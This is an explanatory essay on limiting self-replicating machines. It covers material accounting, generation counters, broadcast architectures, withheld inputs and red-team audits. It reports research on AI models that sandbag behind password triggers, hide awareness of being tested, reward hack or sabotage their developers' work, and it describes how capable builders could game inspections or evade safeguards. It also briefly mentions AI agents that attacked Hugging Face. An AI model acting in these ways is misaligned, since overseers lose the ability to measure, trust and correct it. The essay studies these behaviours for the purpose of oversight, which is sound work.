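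### Counting materials, as nuclear inspectors do

It is easier to hide a machine's abilities than to build copies of it without materials, so inspectors could track parts and metal and look for losses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tracked nuclear material this way for decades to check that countries don't divert it from power stations and fuel plants into weapons.

The IAEA counts plutonium, uranium and thorium. A plant's operator keeps accounts, and inspectors verify them with weighing, chemical samples, seals and cameras. At the end of each accounting period they calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

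opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the answer would be zero.

The IAEA sets its detection goals by how much material a bomb requires and how quickly someone could make one. Its "significant quantity" is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It normally aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready to use in a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

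Measurement error can hide far more than a significant quantity. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's standard figure for the uncertainty of a material balance is about 1% of the amount processed. A large plant may process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the standard deviation is 80 kg. A loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg, for the plant's accounts to have a 95% chance of revealing it with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That is more than 30 significant quantities. If the plant closed its accounts every month and the error shrank in proportion, the detectable loss would be about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. This is why the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and visits.

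Accounting works much better when the material comes in pieces. Fuel for most power reactors arrives in numbered assemblies, which inspectors can simply count. Similarly, a factory that starts the month with 500 motors, receives 120, ships 90 inside finished products and scraps 20 should have 510 left. If inspectors count 504, six are missing, and if six motors are enough for a robot, the inspectors have a reason to search the building. But if the factory also processes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year with an uncertainty of 1%, about 33 tonnes, enough for 33 one-tonne robots, could go missing before an annual balance reliably showed the loss.

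The comparison with nuclear material has two limits. Stolen plutonium, like a smuggled chip, doesn't multiply, so late detection does less harm than it would with a self-replicating machine. Also, all the plutonium in a plant enters through a gate where someone can measure it, whereas a machine that digs up its own ore takes in materials that nobody records.

### Ellery's generation counter

A built-in limit, if it works, doesn't depend on detecting runaway replication in time. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, designed one for robots that would build an industrial base on the Moon. He took the idea from telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres get shorter each time a cell divides, and when they become too short, after roughly 50 divisions in human cells, the cell stops dividing.

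Ellery's robot would store its building instructions in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings that each hold one bit. A tail of blank memory cells leads into the grid, with one cell for each generation of copying that the designers allow. Copying takes four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter keeps track of how many offspring the parent makes in this generation.
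3. The parent builds a blank memory for the offspring, with the shortened tail.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memory.

The parent robot and its offspring must each lose a cell from the tail. When a biological cell divides, the original no longer exists, so it is enough for both daughter cells to have shorter telomeres. A robot still exists after copying itself, and with a full tail it could start again. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to lowering a number in software because removal is more robust.

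The counter is a version of the lower-level rule that uses the length of the tail as the level. This length is a whole number that falls by one each generation, and a machine at zero cannot copy itself. But it measures how much copying a machine is allowed to do, not how much it could do, and the last robot in the line is as capable as the first.

The second counter is the weak point. If a robot makes one copy per generation, it removes a cell from its tail, makes the copy and is finished. If it makes two, both copies need tails of the same length, so the robot has to make the second one without removing another cell. It then needs the second counter to stop it after two copies, and Ellery suggests a toggle switch for this. If the switch sticks, the robot can keep making copies without shortening its tail again.

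He compares this failure to cancer. Telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, is inactive in most healthy body cells but active in 85–90% of human tumours. Most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying from one to another, and tumours under treatment can switch from telomerase to copying. Blocking one way around the counter thus favours cells that use another.

The switch is a serious risk because it must work so many times. Reaching Ellery's target of about 1.5 million robots with two offspring per generation takes 13 generations and about 800,000 rounds of copying. If the switch fails on average once in a million rounds, there is a 55% chance that it fails at least once. With one offspring per generation, a similar population takes 20 or 21 generations but needs no switch. The seven or eight extra generations seem worth accepting to remove the part whose failure permits runaway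 copying.

As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the robot's memory. If the robot began a third copy in one generation, the virus would overwrite the settings of its control circuits so that the robot could no longer build. The trigger would need its own way of counting copies, because a stuck switch will never register a third one.

These measures protect better against faults than against a clever machine. A robot that can build a memory with a tail of 12 cells can also build one with a tail of 100. Ellery's robots would not do so because they follow a fixed program, but a builder that designs its own products could. Inspectors would therefore have to check the tails by counting their cells, which they can do reliably however capable the builder is.

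### Fixed weights and error-correcting codes

The generation counter therefore depends on preventing the robots from learning or changing their instructions. Ellery and Eiben's earlier paper on the same lunar robots, *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, proposes several ways to do this, along with kill switches that cut off essential supplies.

A neural network printed as an electronic circuit would control each robot. Engineers would train the network and then fix its weights, the connection strengths that determine how it behaves, so the robot could not learn anything afterwards. Fixed weights would also let inspectors compare the circuit with the approved design instead of testing how the robot had changed.

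Ellery and Eiben admit that no two printed circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs small adjustments to its weights before it works properly, and a circuit that allows adjustment also allows learning. They leave this problem unresolved. A factory could calibrate each circuit once and then cut the connection that makes adjustment possible. But in a self-replicating system the parent does the factory's job, so it would need to be able to tune its offspring's weights, and could perhaps use that ability to teach the offspring something new.

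They also suggest, without working out the details, letting robots receive messages but not transmit them, so that the robots couldn't pool their computing power. This conflicts with telemetry, because a robot that cannot transmit cannot report its power use or position. Inspectors would have to use separate sensors or visit in person. The restriction also wouldn't stop a parent robot from communicating with its offspring, since the parent writes their memory.

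Their remaining measure is to correct copying errors. Uncorrected mistakes in the instructions accumulate over the generations, and any that help a robot to copy itself will spread. The population would then evolve and could lose its counter. Error-correcting codes add extra bits that let a machine find and repair mistakes. A simple Hamming code turns every four bits into seven, chosen so that any two valid strings differ in at least three places. If one bit flips, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so the machine can restore it.

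Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, and they would like one in 10¹⁵. If the instructions are a billion bits long, the routine rate means an average of one error per copy, and the better rate means about one error per million copies. Engineers can reach any error rate above zero by nesting error-correcting codes, though this takes more memory. Because the rate can't reach zero, Ellery and Eiben accept that these codes may slow evolution but not stop it.

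The Foresight Guidelines recommend that a replicator encrypt its instructions so that any copying mistake scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy would then not work at all, instead of working slightly differently.

Both methods guard against accidents. A builder that changes the instructions on purpose can recalculate the check bits or, if it has the key, encrypt the new version. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control machines that learn or evolve. They think "partial control is more dangerous than no control", because it creates an illusion of safety.

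### Monitoring the internal activity of AI systems

Useful builders will probably have to learn, so inspectors can't always rely on fixed weights. They could instead watch what a machine's controller is computing. If the controller is an AI model, researchers already have some tools for this.

The need is growing because what models write reveals less about their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason his team at Anthropic has moved towards practical safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who reads only what these models write may miss more of what they are doing.

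Monitors of internal activity examine a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. The simplest of these monitors use probes, small programs trained to recognise a particular pattern. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it as it happens. A similar probe might raise an alarm when a robot's controller began planning a copy of itself, though nobody appears to have tried this.

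A probe finds only what its designers trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool, which uses two copies of the model under examination. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

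This is very relevant to machines that hide their abilities, because a product that behaves differently at inspection has to detect that it is being inspected. If its controller represents "this is a test" and the monitor can read that, inspectors know to distrust the score. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings by other methods.

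Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activity. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

A builder under the lower-level rule would also have the advantage of designing its products' controllers. It could choose a type of network that existing monitors can't interpret, and it might do so innocently, because that type worked better. Inspectors could refuse any product whose controller they can't monitor, but they would then have to turn down some of the builder's best designs, including harmless ones, until their tools could interpret those controllers.

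## Does keeping the instructions outside the machine prevent copying?

Inspectors would have much less reason to monitor a product's controller if the controller held no building instructions. In a *broadcast architecture*, a machine receives its instructions step by step from outside and stores none of them, so it can copy itself only while someone is transmitting. Researchers developed the idea specifically for self-replicating machines, mostly ones the size of large molecules, so there are published designs to examine.

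### Laing, Drexler and Merkle

Von Neumann's self-copying machine carried its own blueprints, as living cells do. The lunar factories that engineers designed for NASA in 1980 also carried their own, as did the "assembler" that the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, a tiny machine for building things molecule by molecule. But Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine can copy itself without carrying any blueprints. The NASA study also considered a lunar factory that workers on Earth would run by remote control.

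According to Freitas and Merkle, Richard Laing and John Holland anticipated part of the idea. Laing described free-floating machines that respond to signals spreading through a fluid, and noted that more complex signals allow simpler machines. Holland developed a formal theory of machines that communicate by broadcast. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed replacing an assembler's computer and stored instructions with a broadcast, which could be sent as pressure waves.

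Ralph Merkle went further in the same year. His first design still had a computer on board, but each assembler would store only the part of the broadcast relevant to it. By December he had moved the computer out as well, so that one large, ordinary computer would do all the calculation. Freitas and Merkle quote his description of the resulting machines as "gutless wonders", barely able to carry out an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

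Keeping the instructions outside the machine had attractions besides safety. A machine without a computer or a memory is smaller and easier to copy, and its operator can switch it to a new task by changing the signal. Cells use a similar arrangement. The nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without holding any genes. Although a ribosome can't multiply on its own, the whole cell can because it includes the nucleus.

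### One copying cycle

Freitas and Merkle's own assembler, which exists only on paper, is a good example of how copying by broadcast would work. It goes through these steps:

1. A central computer works out every arm movement needed to build one device.
2. A sound generator beside a liquid-filled chamber sends the movements as pressure pulses, at 10 million pulses a second.
3. A piston on the device moves with the pulses and drives two small arms. Freitas and Merkle use the same pulses to supply the device's power.
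4. The arms build a second device from molecules in the liquid. They work in a sealed space inside the first device, which then pushes the new one out.
5. Both devices respond to the next round of pulses, so two become four.
6. Once there are enough devices, the operator changes the pulses and they all start making something else. If the operator stops the sound, they all stop.

Every device receives the same broadcast, so the operator controls the number of generations. Sending the copying program ten times turns one device into 1,024, and sending it twenty times makes just over a million. The operator ends the lineage by no longer transmitting, which takes no more effort with a million devices than with two and doesn't require anyone to rank the machines.

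Taken literally, the lower-level rule forbids all this, because each device builds another at its own level. But a device builds nothing when the sound is off, so it is more sensible to treat the computer, the sound generator and the devices as one machine. Each new device ranks far below that machine. Generation rank also depends on the sound, since a device's rank drops from full to 0 when the sound is off.

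### Controlling access to information

Margins and metrics require inspectors to estimate what a product can do. With a broadcast architecture, they have to find out whether the product has anywhere to keep instructions, who can transmit to it, and who holds the plans. Checking for memory is feasible even if the builder is far more capable than the inspectors, because a device made of a piston and two arms has few places to hide it. The plans are also all in one place, so inspectors can examine a program before anyone transmits it.

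However, information is harder to withhold than materials. A machine that depends on an outside supply of motors needs new motors for every copy, but it needs the instructions only once, and nobody can take them back if they leak.

Encryption helps with part of this. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, suggests encrypting the broadcast and sending it to machines that have no instructions on board. Outsiders then can't read the signal if they intercept it, and the machines don't respond to false instructions. But each machine has to decrypt the signal before acting on it, so anyone who can take one apart may find the key. Decryption also requires some computing power. Merkle's gutless wonders have none, so anyone who could make the right sounds could control them.

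Larger robots would probably need computers for another reason. A robot that only follows a broadcast can't correct its own errors, so its copies may get worse and worse, as they did in the simulation by Kabamba's group. Molecular machines may avoid this because atoms bond at fixed distances, but a robot that digs on the Moon has to detect where the rocks are. It could send its sensor readings to the central computer and wait for a reply. That works for a few robots, but with thousands it would be much cheaper to give each one a processor and memory so that it can make its own decisions.

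### Withheld inputs

Designers can withhold materials as well as information. Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin" for a part that a machine needs to finish a copy but can't make and must get from outside, much as people must get vitamins from food.

A design can keep the instructions outside the machine and also rely on parts made elsewhere. In a scheme called exponential assembly, tiny robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the arms receive their instructions and power from outside and assemble parts that a separate process has already made. Someone who stole an arm would also need the parts, the power supply and the program to start a new population.

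The Foresight Guidelines recommend both methods, alongside termination dates and encrypted blueprints. In the version that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, a device might depend absolutely on one artificial fuel, or on artificial vitamins that don't exist in nature. It might also need a broadcast to replicate, or even to operate. The guidelines also suggest routing the control signals throughout the device, so that nobody can remove an arm and use it separately.

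A 2004 version from the Foresight Institute turned the guidelines into scorecards on which companies and professionals rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Under this version, any self-replicating machine should need something "available only where deliberately provided", which could be information, materials, components or energy. It also recommends avoiding self-replicating machines except in approved circumstances.

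The guidelines had some influence. Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company where both Freitas and Merkle worked, endorsed them in 2000. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

Withholding an input no longer prevents copying if machines can make it themselves, and there is an ordinary commercial reason to build machines that can. Merkle expected early assemblers to depend almost completely on ready-made compounds. Later models would make any compounds that were cheaper to produce internally, and suppliers would stop providing them. Each improvement would leave one fewer input to withhold, even if nobody was trying to evade a safeguard. Inspectors would have to specify which inputs must come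 from outside and reject any product that could make one, however much money it would save.

### Salt and metal on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben designed two such dependencies into their lunar robots, and each would act as a kill switch. The first is salt. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the robots would need shipments of salt from Earth. Ellery and Eiben say that without it the robots could not make aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, or the chemicals for one of their main ways of extracting metal. The second is a supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which all come from asteroid material at a few places on the Moon. A central mine near the lunar south pole would supply them. If it closed, the robots could no longer make tool steel, several magnetic alloys, or the cathodes in their vacuum tubes.

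It is sensible to have one switch on Earth and another on the Moon, because a fault or hijacking at one site leaves the other working. Ellery and Eiben treat the switches as the last line of defence, after measures against learning and copying errors.

They also warn that central supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows, but this is an advantage for safety. Suppose 1,000 robots could double in number every month, but the hub can supply materials for only 1,000 new ones a month. After a year there would be at most 13,000 robots, compared with about 4 million if supplies were unlimited. The hub makes growth linear instead of exponential, even if nobody notices a problem and operates the switch.

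How quickly a kill switch works depends on how much of the input the robots already have. Ellery and Eiben's chemistry recycles much of its salt, since the robots use it mainly to process other materials. Suppose one copy requires a fixed ration of salt in circulation, and 1% of it is lost each time. One ration would then last for about 100 copies, although the robots would have to make them in gradually smaller batches. Recycling more of the salt would make the industry more efficient but would also slow the switch. The robots could also save a little of each delivery. If 1,000 robots each set aside a tenth of a ration, they would have enough for 100 copies before any recycling. The hub could limit this by measuring losses and replacing only what the robots had used.

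Whether the switches work also depends on location. Ellery and Eiben say the salt switch would not work on Mars, and Ellery says neither switch would work for a self-replicating interstellar probe, which would be far from any central supplier. Even fewer inputs are unavailable on Earth. Jacobstein says governments can partly control nuclear weapons by limiting access to uranium and plutonium, whereas mature nanotechnology could use carbon. A withheld input on Earth would therefore have to be something artificial and hard to make, such as an advanced computer chip.

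### Factories without free-standing replicators

The central supplier could go further and make whole robots. Ellery and Eiben consider this, including a version called EvoSphere in which robots may recombine their designs freely but only one production centre can build robots from them. Shutting the centre would end all reproduction but leave existing robots working. Ellery and Eiben call full centralisation the most aggressive option and reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

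Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler thought molecular manufacturing could work without free-standing replicators. Their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) argues that small self-copying machines would be needlessly inefficient. A factory could instead contain many specialised tools, fixed in place, that make small parts and pass them to larger tools for assembly. According to Jacobstein, a tool removed from such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

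In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology explains that a replicator that could run wild would need to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry and interpret blueprints, break down whatever chemicals it found, and make parts, while the factory's tools can only make parts. Sitaker notes that this is in effect a broadcast architecture, because the tools follow a program they cannot access.

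However, a factory whose tools are fixed in place may still be able to copy itself. If it can make and assemble every tool it contains, it can make another factory from purchased materials. Inspectors would have to test the whole factory for closure, as they would a fleet. Factories are much easier to find and cut off from supplies than a swarm of free replicators, because they are large, stay in one place and need deliveries.

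### Accidents and mutation

Most of these designs address the risk that a harmless machine goes wrong, and broadcasting the instructions is a strong protection against this. A machine that stores no instructions can't pass mutated ones to its offspring, and one that escapes from its chamber receives no signal. Freitas and Merkle say the architecture virtually eliminates the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. A bent arm may still build bent arms, but such physical faults can't turn a piston and two arms into a machine that works without the broadcast.

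The online forum post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* suggests a different protection against mutation. Nanobots, robots too small to see, would download their instructions from a "master nanobot" instead of copying their own. The master would keep its instructions in a different format, which can produce ordinary copies but not another master copy. A new master would have to get its instructions from a larger, second-order master, and so on upwards. This resembles the lower-level rule, but it ranks copies of the instructions instead of machines, so that no copy can produce another at its own level.

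Suppose each machine supplies 1,000 machines in the tier below. One second-order master supplies 1,000 masters, which supply a million nanobots. A mutation in one nanobot's instructions affects only that nanobot, and a mutation in one master's instructions affects at most 1,000 nanobots. The system fails if a mutation creates an entirely new way of copying instructions, but the author thinks this is less likely than a mutation that disables an error check.

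The author soon doubted that the tiers were necessary, and after a comment by Thomas Kwa concluded that checksums and error-correcting codes were probably enough. According to one comment on the post, error-correcting computer memory already has an error rate nine orders of magnitude better than that of human DNA. According to another, the tiers only move the problem up a level, since people would then have to worry about mutated masters. The author replied that machines near the top would be fewer and larger, and so might be easier to control or destroy.

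The tiers are a weaker defence than a broadcast architecture against a capable machine, because each nanobot downloads and keeps a complete set of instructions. A random mutation is unlikely to turn these instructions into a master copy, but a machine that understood them could copy them and ignore the format.

### How much memory a copy needs

A broadcast architecture is safe from recording only if the machines can't store the instructions they receive. A billion-bit program won't fit in a machine that holds a million bits, but 1,000 such machines could store it together, each holding a different part. Ten doublings are enough to get from one machine to 1,000.

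The limit therefore applies to the population and not to the individual machine. If the program takes *D* bits and each machine can spare *m* bits, the machines can't store the program as long as their number *N* satisfies

*N* < *D*/*m*.

With a million spare bits each, the population must stay below 1,000. With a thousand spare bits each, it must stay below a million.

Breakdowns make the task somewhat harder for the machines. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of breaking down, and each holds the only copy of its part, they will almost certainly lose some of the program. If three machines hold each part, the chance of losing any of it falls to about 0.1%, but they need 3,000 machines. Compression makes the task easier, because a stream of arm movements is likely to be very repetitive. If the machines could shrink it to a tenth of its length, 100 machines would be enough without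 spares. Inspectors should therefore use a low estimate of *D*.

How strict the limit is depends on the memory technology. Ellery's lunar robots would use magnetic core memory, which they could make from lunar materials. In the 1960s, core memory stored about a million bits per cubic metre. At that density, a billion bits would fill 1,000 cubic metres, a 10-metre cube that no robot could hide. Core rope memory, a read-only type that stores data in the pattern of its wiring, holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres. Ellery says newer manufacturing methods might improve on these densities, but calls this conjectural. His robots carry their instructions, so either the instructions would have to be much shorter than a billion bits or the robots would have to be very large.

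Modern chips remove the limit almost entirely. Sitaker wrote in 2016 that worrying about space for the program might seem "quaint" when a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, had a gigabyte of memory. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, enough for eight copies of the program. A gigabyte of core memory would take up 8,000 cubic metres, more than three Olympic swimming pools. Chips are therefore an especially important input to withhold from robots that can't make them, because a single stolen chip could hold all the instructions.

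The limit may still work for very small machines. Sitaker suggests that self-replicating robots could eventually be too small to hold even a few hundred thousand bits. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* discusses a molecular robot arm of about 4 million atoms, not counting its base or gripper. Even at one bit per atom, which is far denser than any computer memory on sale, storing a billion bits would take 250 such arms.

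Robots with AI controllers are at the other extreme. A neural network with a billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 billion bits. Inspectors can't demand that such a robot have no memory, and it would be difficult to prove that the weights contain no blueprint.

Machines that can handle materials could also store information outside themselves. Suppose robots punch holes in sheet metal, with one square millimetre for each bit. A billion bits would cover 1,000 square metres, about the area of four tennis courts. At ten bits a second, one robot would take about three years, but 1,000 robots would finish in 28 hours. Inspectors who only opened up the robots would miss this information, though they might notice the metal.

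### Copying without a recording

A capable machine may not need external instructions to make a copy, because examining a machine's parts reveals a great deal about how to build it. Freitas and Merkle describe replication by component analysis, in which one machine inspects another and identifies the type and position of each part. This may disturb the machine being inspected, so the inspecting arm has to restore whatever it alters.

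Laing proposed that a machine could inspect itself. In one version, which Freitas and Merkle quote, the machine acts on each piece of the description as it acquires it, without storing any of it. It might examine one joint, build a matching joint, and move on to the next. This avoids the memory limit, so a machine that holds a thousand bits could copy a design that takes a billion bits to describe. The machine would still need suitable sensors, and inspecting a finished part isn't always enough to work out how to make it. A steel gear's shape is easy to measure, but its hardness depends on how it was heated and cooled.

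Merkle's gutless wonders have no sensors and can't do any of this. A robot with cameras, arms and good engineering knowledge might, and it could also design a new machine without copying an existing one. Withholding instructions would slow such a robot down, but probably not for long.

The same skill helps a builder replace withheld inputs. Without salt, Ellery and Eiben's robots could not make the magnets for their motors. But an induction motor has no permanent magnets, so a builder that knew this could try to redesign the robots to use one, then look for substitutes for the other materials that depend on salt. Inspectors can test whether a given design works without an input, but it is much harder for them to show that no design would, especially when the builder knows more about motors than they do.

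### Who controls the transmitter?

Even the simplest machines will copy themselves if the wrong person is transmitting. If the builder runs the transmitter, keeping instructions out of its products hardly limits the builder, because it can send them the copying program at any time. The emergency stop then protects people only if they can cut the builder off from every transmitter its products can receive signals from.

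A signal is also difficult to contain. One machine at the edge of the broadcast area could relay it to others outside, which would continue copying for as long as the original transmission lasted. The transmitter could send different parts of the program to different machines so that none received all of it, but the machines could combine their parts if they found a way to communicate, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

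The people who developed these safeguards acknowledged their limits, and all of them wanted safe design combined with a ban and enforcement. Jacobstein writes that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can circumvent most guidelines and embedded controls, and that defending against one may require active monitoring. Freitas and Merkle note that having a safe version of a technology doesn't stop someone from building a dangerous one. In 2000, Freitas called for an international moratorium on machines that replicate by foraging for their own materials, partly because broadcast designs offered a safer alternative. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

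Under the lower-level rule, the adversary may be the builder that designed the products and wrote the program. Inspectors can take over the transmitter and deny the builder any tools of its own, so that it can only submit programs for them to send. This is probably the strongest form of the defence, because every copy then depends on a human decision. But the inspectors have to judge each program, which may consist of billions of small arm movements. They could simulate the program and examine the machine it produces, but they would have to recognise a hidden memory, or a sensor that could be used for self-inspection, in a design by a better engineer than they are.

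## What can adversarial testing of designs show?

Inspectors who can't find a hidden memory by reading a design can give the design to a *red team*, a group that tries to misuse it as an attacker would. Computer security adopted this practice from military exercises. Under the lower-level rule, a red team separate from the inspectors would take a design they had approved as lower-level and try to make the machine, or a fleet of such machines, exceed its rating.

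The team's successes are more informative than its failures. If the team gets an approved robot to copy itself, everyone can watch it happen, and nobody has to trust the team's judgement or understand the builder's design. A failure could mean that the design is sound, or that the team lacked time, parts or ideas.

### How an exercise could run

Nobody seems to have published a red-team procedure for machines that build machines, but practice in AI testing suggests one. Suppose a builder at level 100 is allowed to make products up to level 70, and inspectors have approved its pipe-fitting robot at level 40.

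1. A referee who answers to neither the builder nor the inspectors takes three robots at random from the production line. The team also receives the blueprints, the control software and the inspectors' report.
2. The team may retrain the controller, replace its software and add anything on a fixed list, such as $20,000 worth of standard parts and two other approved machines.
3. Six people have four weeks, or about 960 person-hours.
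4. The team succeeds if a robot scores above 70, or if the robots make a working copy from the listed parts and the copy makes another. The referee repeats any success with a fresh robot.
5. The team also tries its successful methods on an ordinary robot that really is at level 40. If that robot improves just as much, the ability came from the added parts and not from the builder's design.
6. After a success, the inspectors suspend the approval, recall the robots already in use and look for the same weakness in other designs. They also decide whether the metric has to change. A new team tests the corrected design, because the old team will tend to repeat the attack that worked.
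7. If the team fails, the approval stands. The inspectors record what the team tried, and reopen the case if someone thinks of a new method or new parts come on the market.

The result depends largely on which parts and equipment the testers may use. A good team with a machine shop and a powerful computer could make almost any machine copy itself, while a team given no parts would only be repeating the inspection. A reasonable list would cover what an owner or a thief could realistically obtain.

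### A blind audit of five AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute has run a similar exercise on software, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to *sandbag*, or hide their ability in tests. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which two. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each honest model was, and to give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

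Both sandbaggers did better when their input contained a kind of password. Without it, one model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model, including its mistakes. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Its password was a list of tools indented with two spaces instead of the usual four, which unlocked its full ability.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity. They correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One honest model was a copy of a small model that the other team had padded to look larger. The auditors expected more from it, so its ordinary failings looked suspicious.

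They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that they became 96% confident it was sandbagging, up from 25%. Their total improved only to two out of five. They ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where later analysis showed it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

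Training also improved some of the honest models. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they only had to repeat the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. That is fairly good news for the lower-level rule, since inspectors need to know how much a product can do, not whether it was hiding its ability. But a team that shows a robot how to wind a motor may have taught it something new, so the exercise needs an ordinary robot for comparison.

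Another blind audit went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor, working with an automated one, correctly classified all five within two hours. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection, and the automated auditor alone caught only one. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its summaries and average scores obscured these cases among thousands of others. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A red team should likewise report the worst thing a robot did, because one completed copy matters more than the average of 2,000 trials.

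In both audits the auditors could run the models as they liked, but only training exposed Cedar. Access to the models' internals helped less. The probes had pointed to Cedar during the first phase, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, while tools that read or altered internal activity did less well. If this carries over to robots, a red team gains more from being able to modify a machine and run it in many settings than from extra time studying the blueprints.

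### Planted designs

If a red team breaks no designs in a year, the designs may be good, or the team may be bad at finding flaws. Inspectors can test the team by mixing designs they know game the metric in with the ordinary ones and counting how many it catches. They also need to include designs they know are sound, to count false alarms.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a test of this kind in medicine. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke and made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as a reversed effect for a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. The three runs on any one model always agreed, so the test amounts to 24 trials, and the 95% confidence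 interval runs from 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

The detection rate applies to the three kinds of flaw that the researchers planted. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra named all of them, and a simple script written to look for them found all 24. Liu and Yang point out that their study doesn't show how the model would do with a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about, which is the harder problem for an inspector.

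The AI auditor also listed an average of 17 problems for each sound model and 10 for each flawed one. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but very small. A red team that has to demonstrate its attack on a real robot will produce far fewer such reports.

A team needs many planted designs to establish that its detection rate is high. If it catches all of them, and the designs are independent, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least the figure in the table.

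| Planted designs, all caught | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Catching three saboteurs out of three, as Anthropic's auditor did, is therefore compatible with a method that misses more than half of them.

Inspectors can also use planted designs to estimate how many gamed designs they have missed, as software testers have done with planted bugs. If they catch 20 of 25 planted designs and also find eight gamed designs that nobody planted, there were probably about ten unplanted ones in total, so about two remain undiscovered. This works only if the builder's tricks are as easy to find as the planted ones. Those tricks will usually be harder to find, so the estimate of two should be treated as a minimum. Inspectors could get more realistic planted designs by paying a rival builder for every gamed design that gets past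 them.

A planted self-copier is a hazard because it can copy itself. Inspectors could keep such designs in simulation, or make them depend on a part that only the inspectors hold. But the team may notice the unusual part and guess that the design was planted.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team attacks 300 designs and breaks none of them. If 1% of all designs were breakable, the chance of breaking none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of designs are breakable. If all *n* attacks fail, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

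The limit is higher if the trials are less informative than they look. If the 300 attacks were three similar attempts on each of 100 designs, the limit rises to about 3%. If the team catches only 80% of planted designs, 300 separate designs give a limit of about 1.25%, because the team's own misses account for some of the failed attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 designs are a random sample of what builders will submit, but a builder chooses its designs. Suppose one possible design in 10,000 can defeat the red team. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. A builder that knows how to find these designs can submit only those, so that all its products are gamed even though the estimate of "below 1%" was correct for designs in general.

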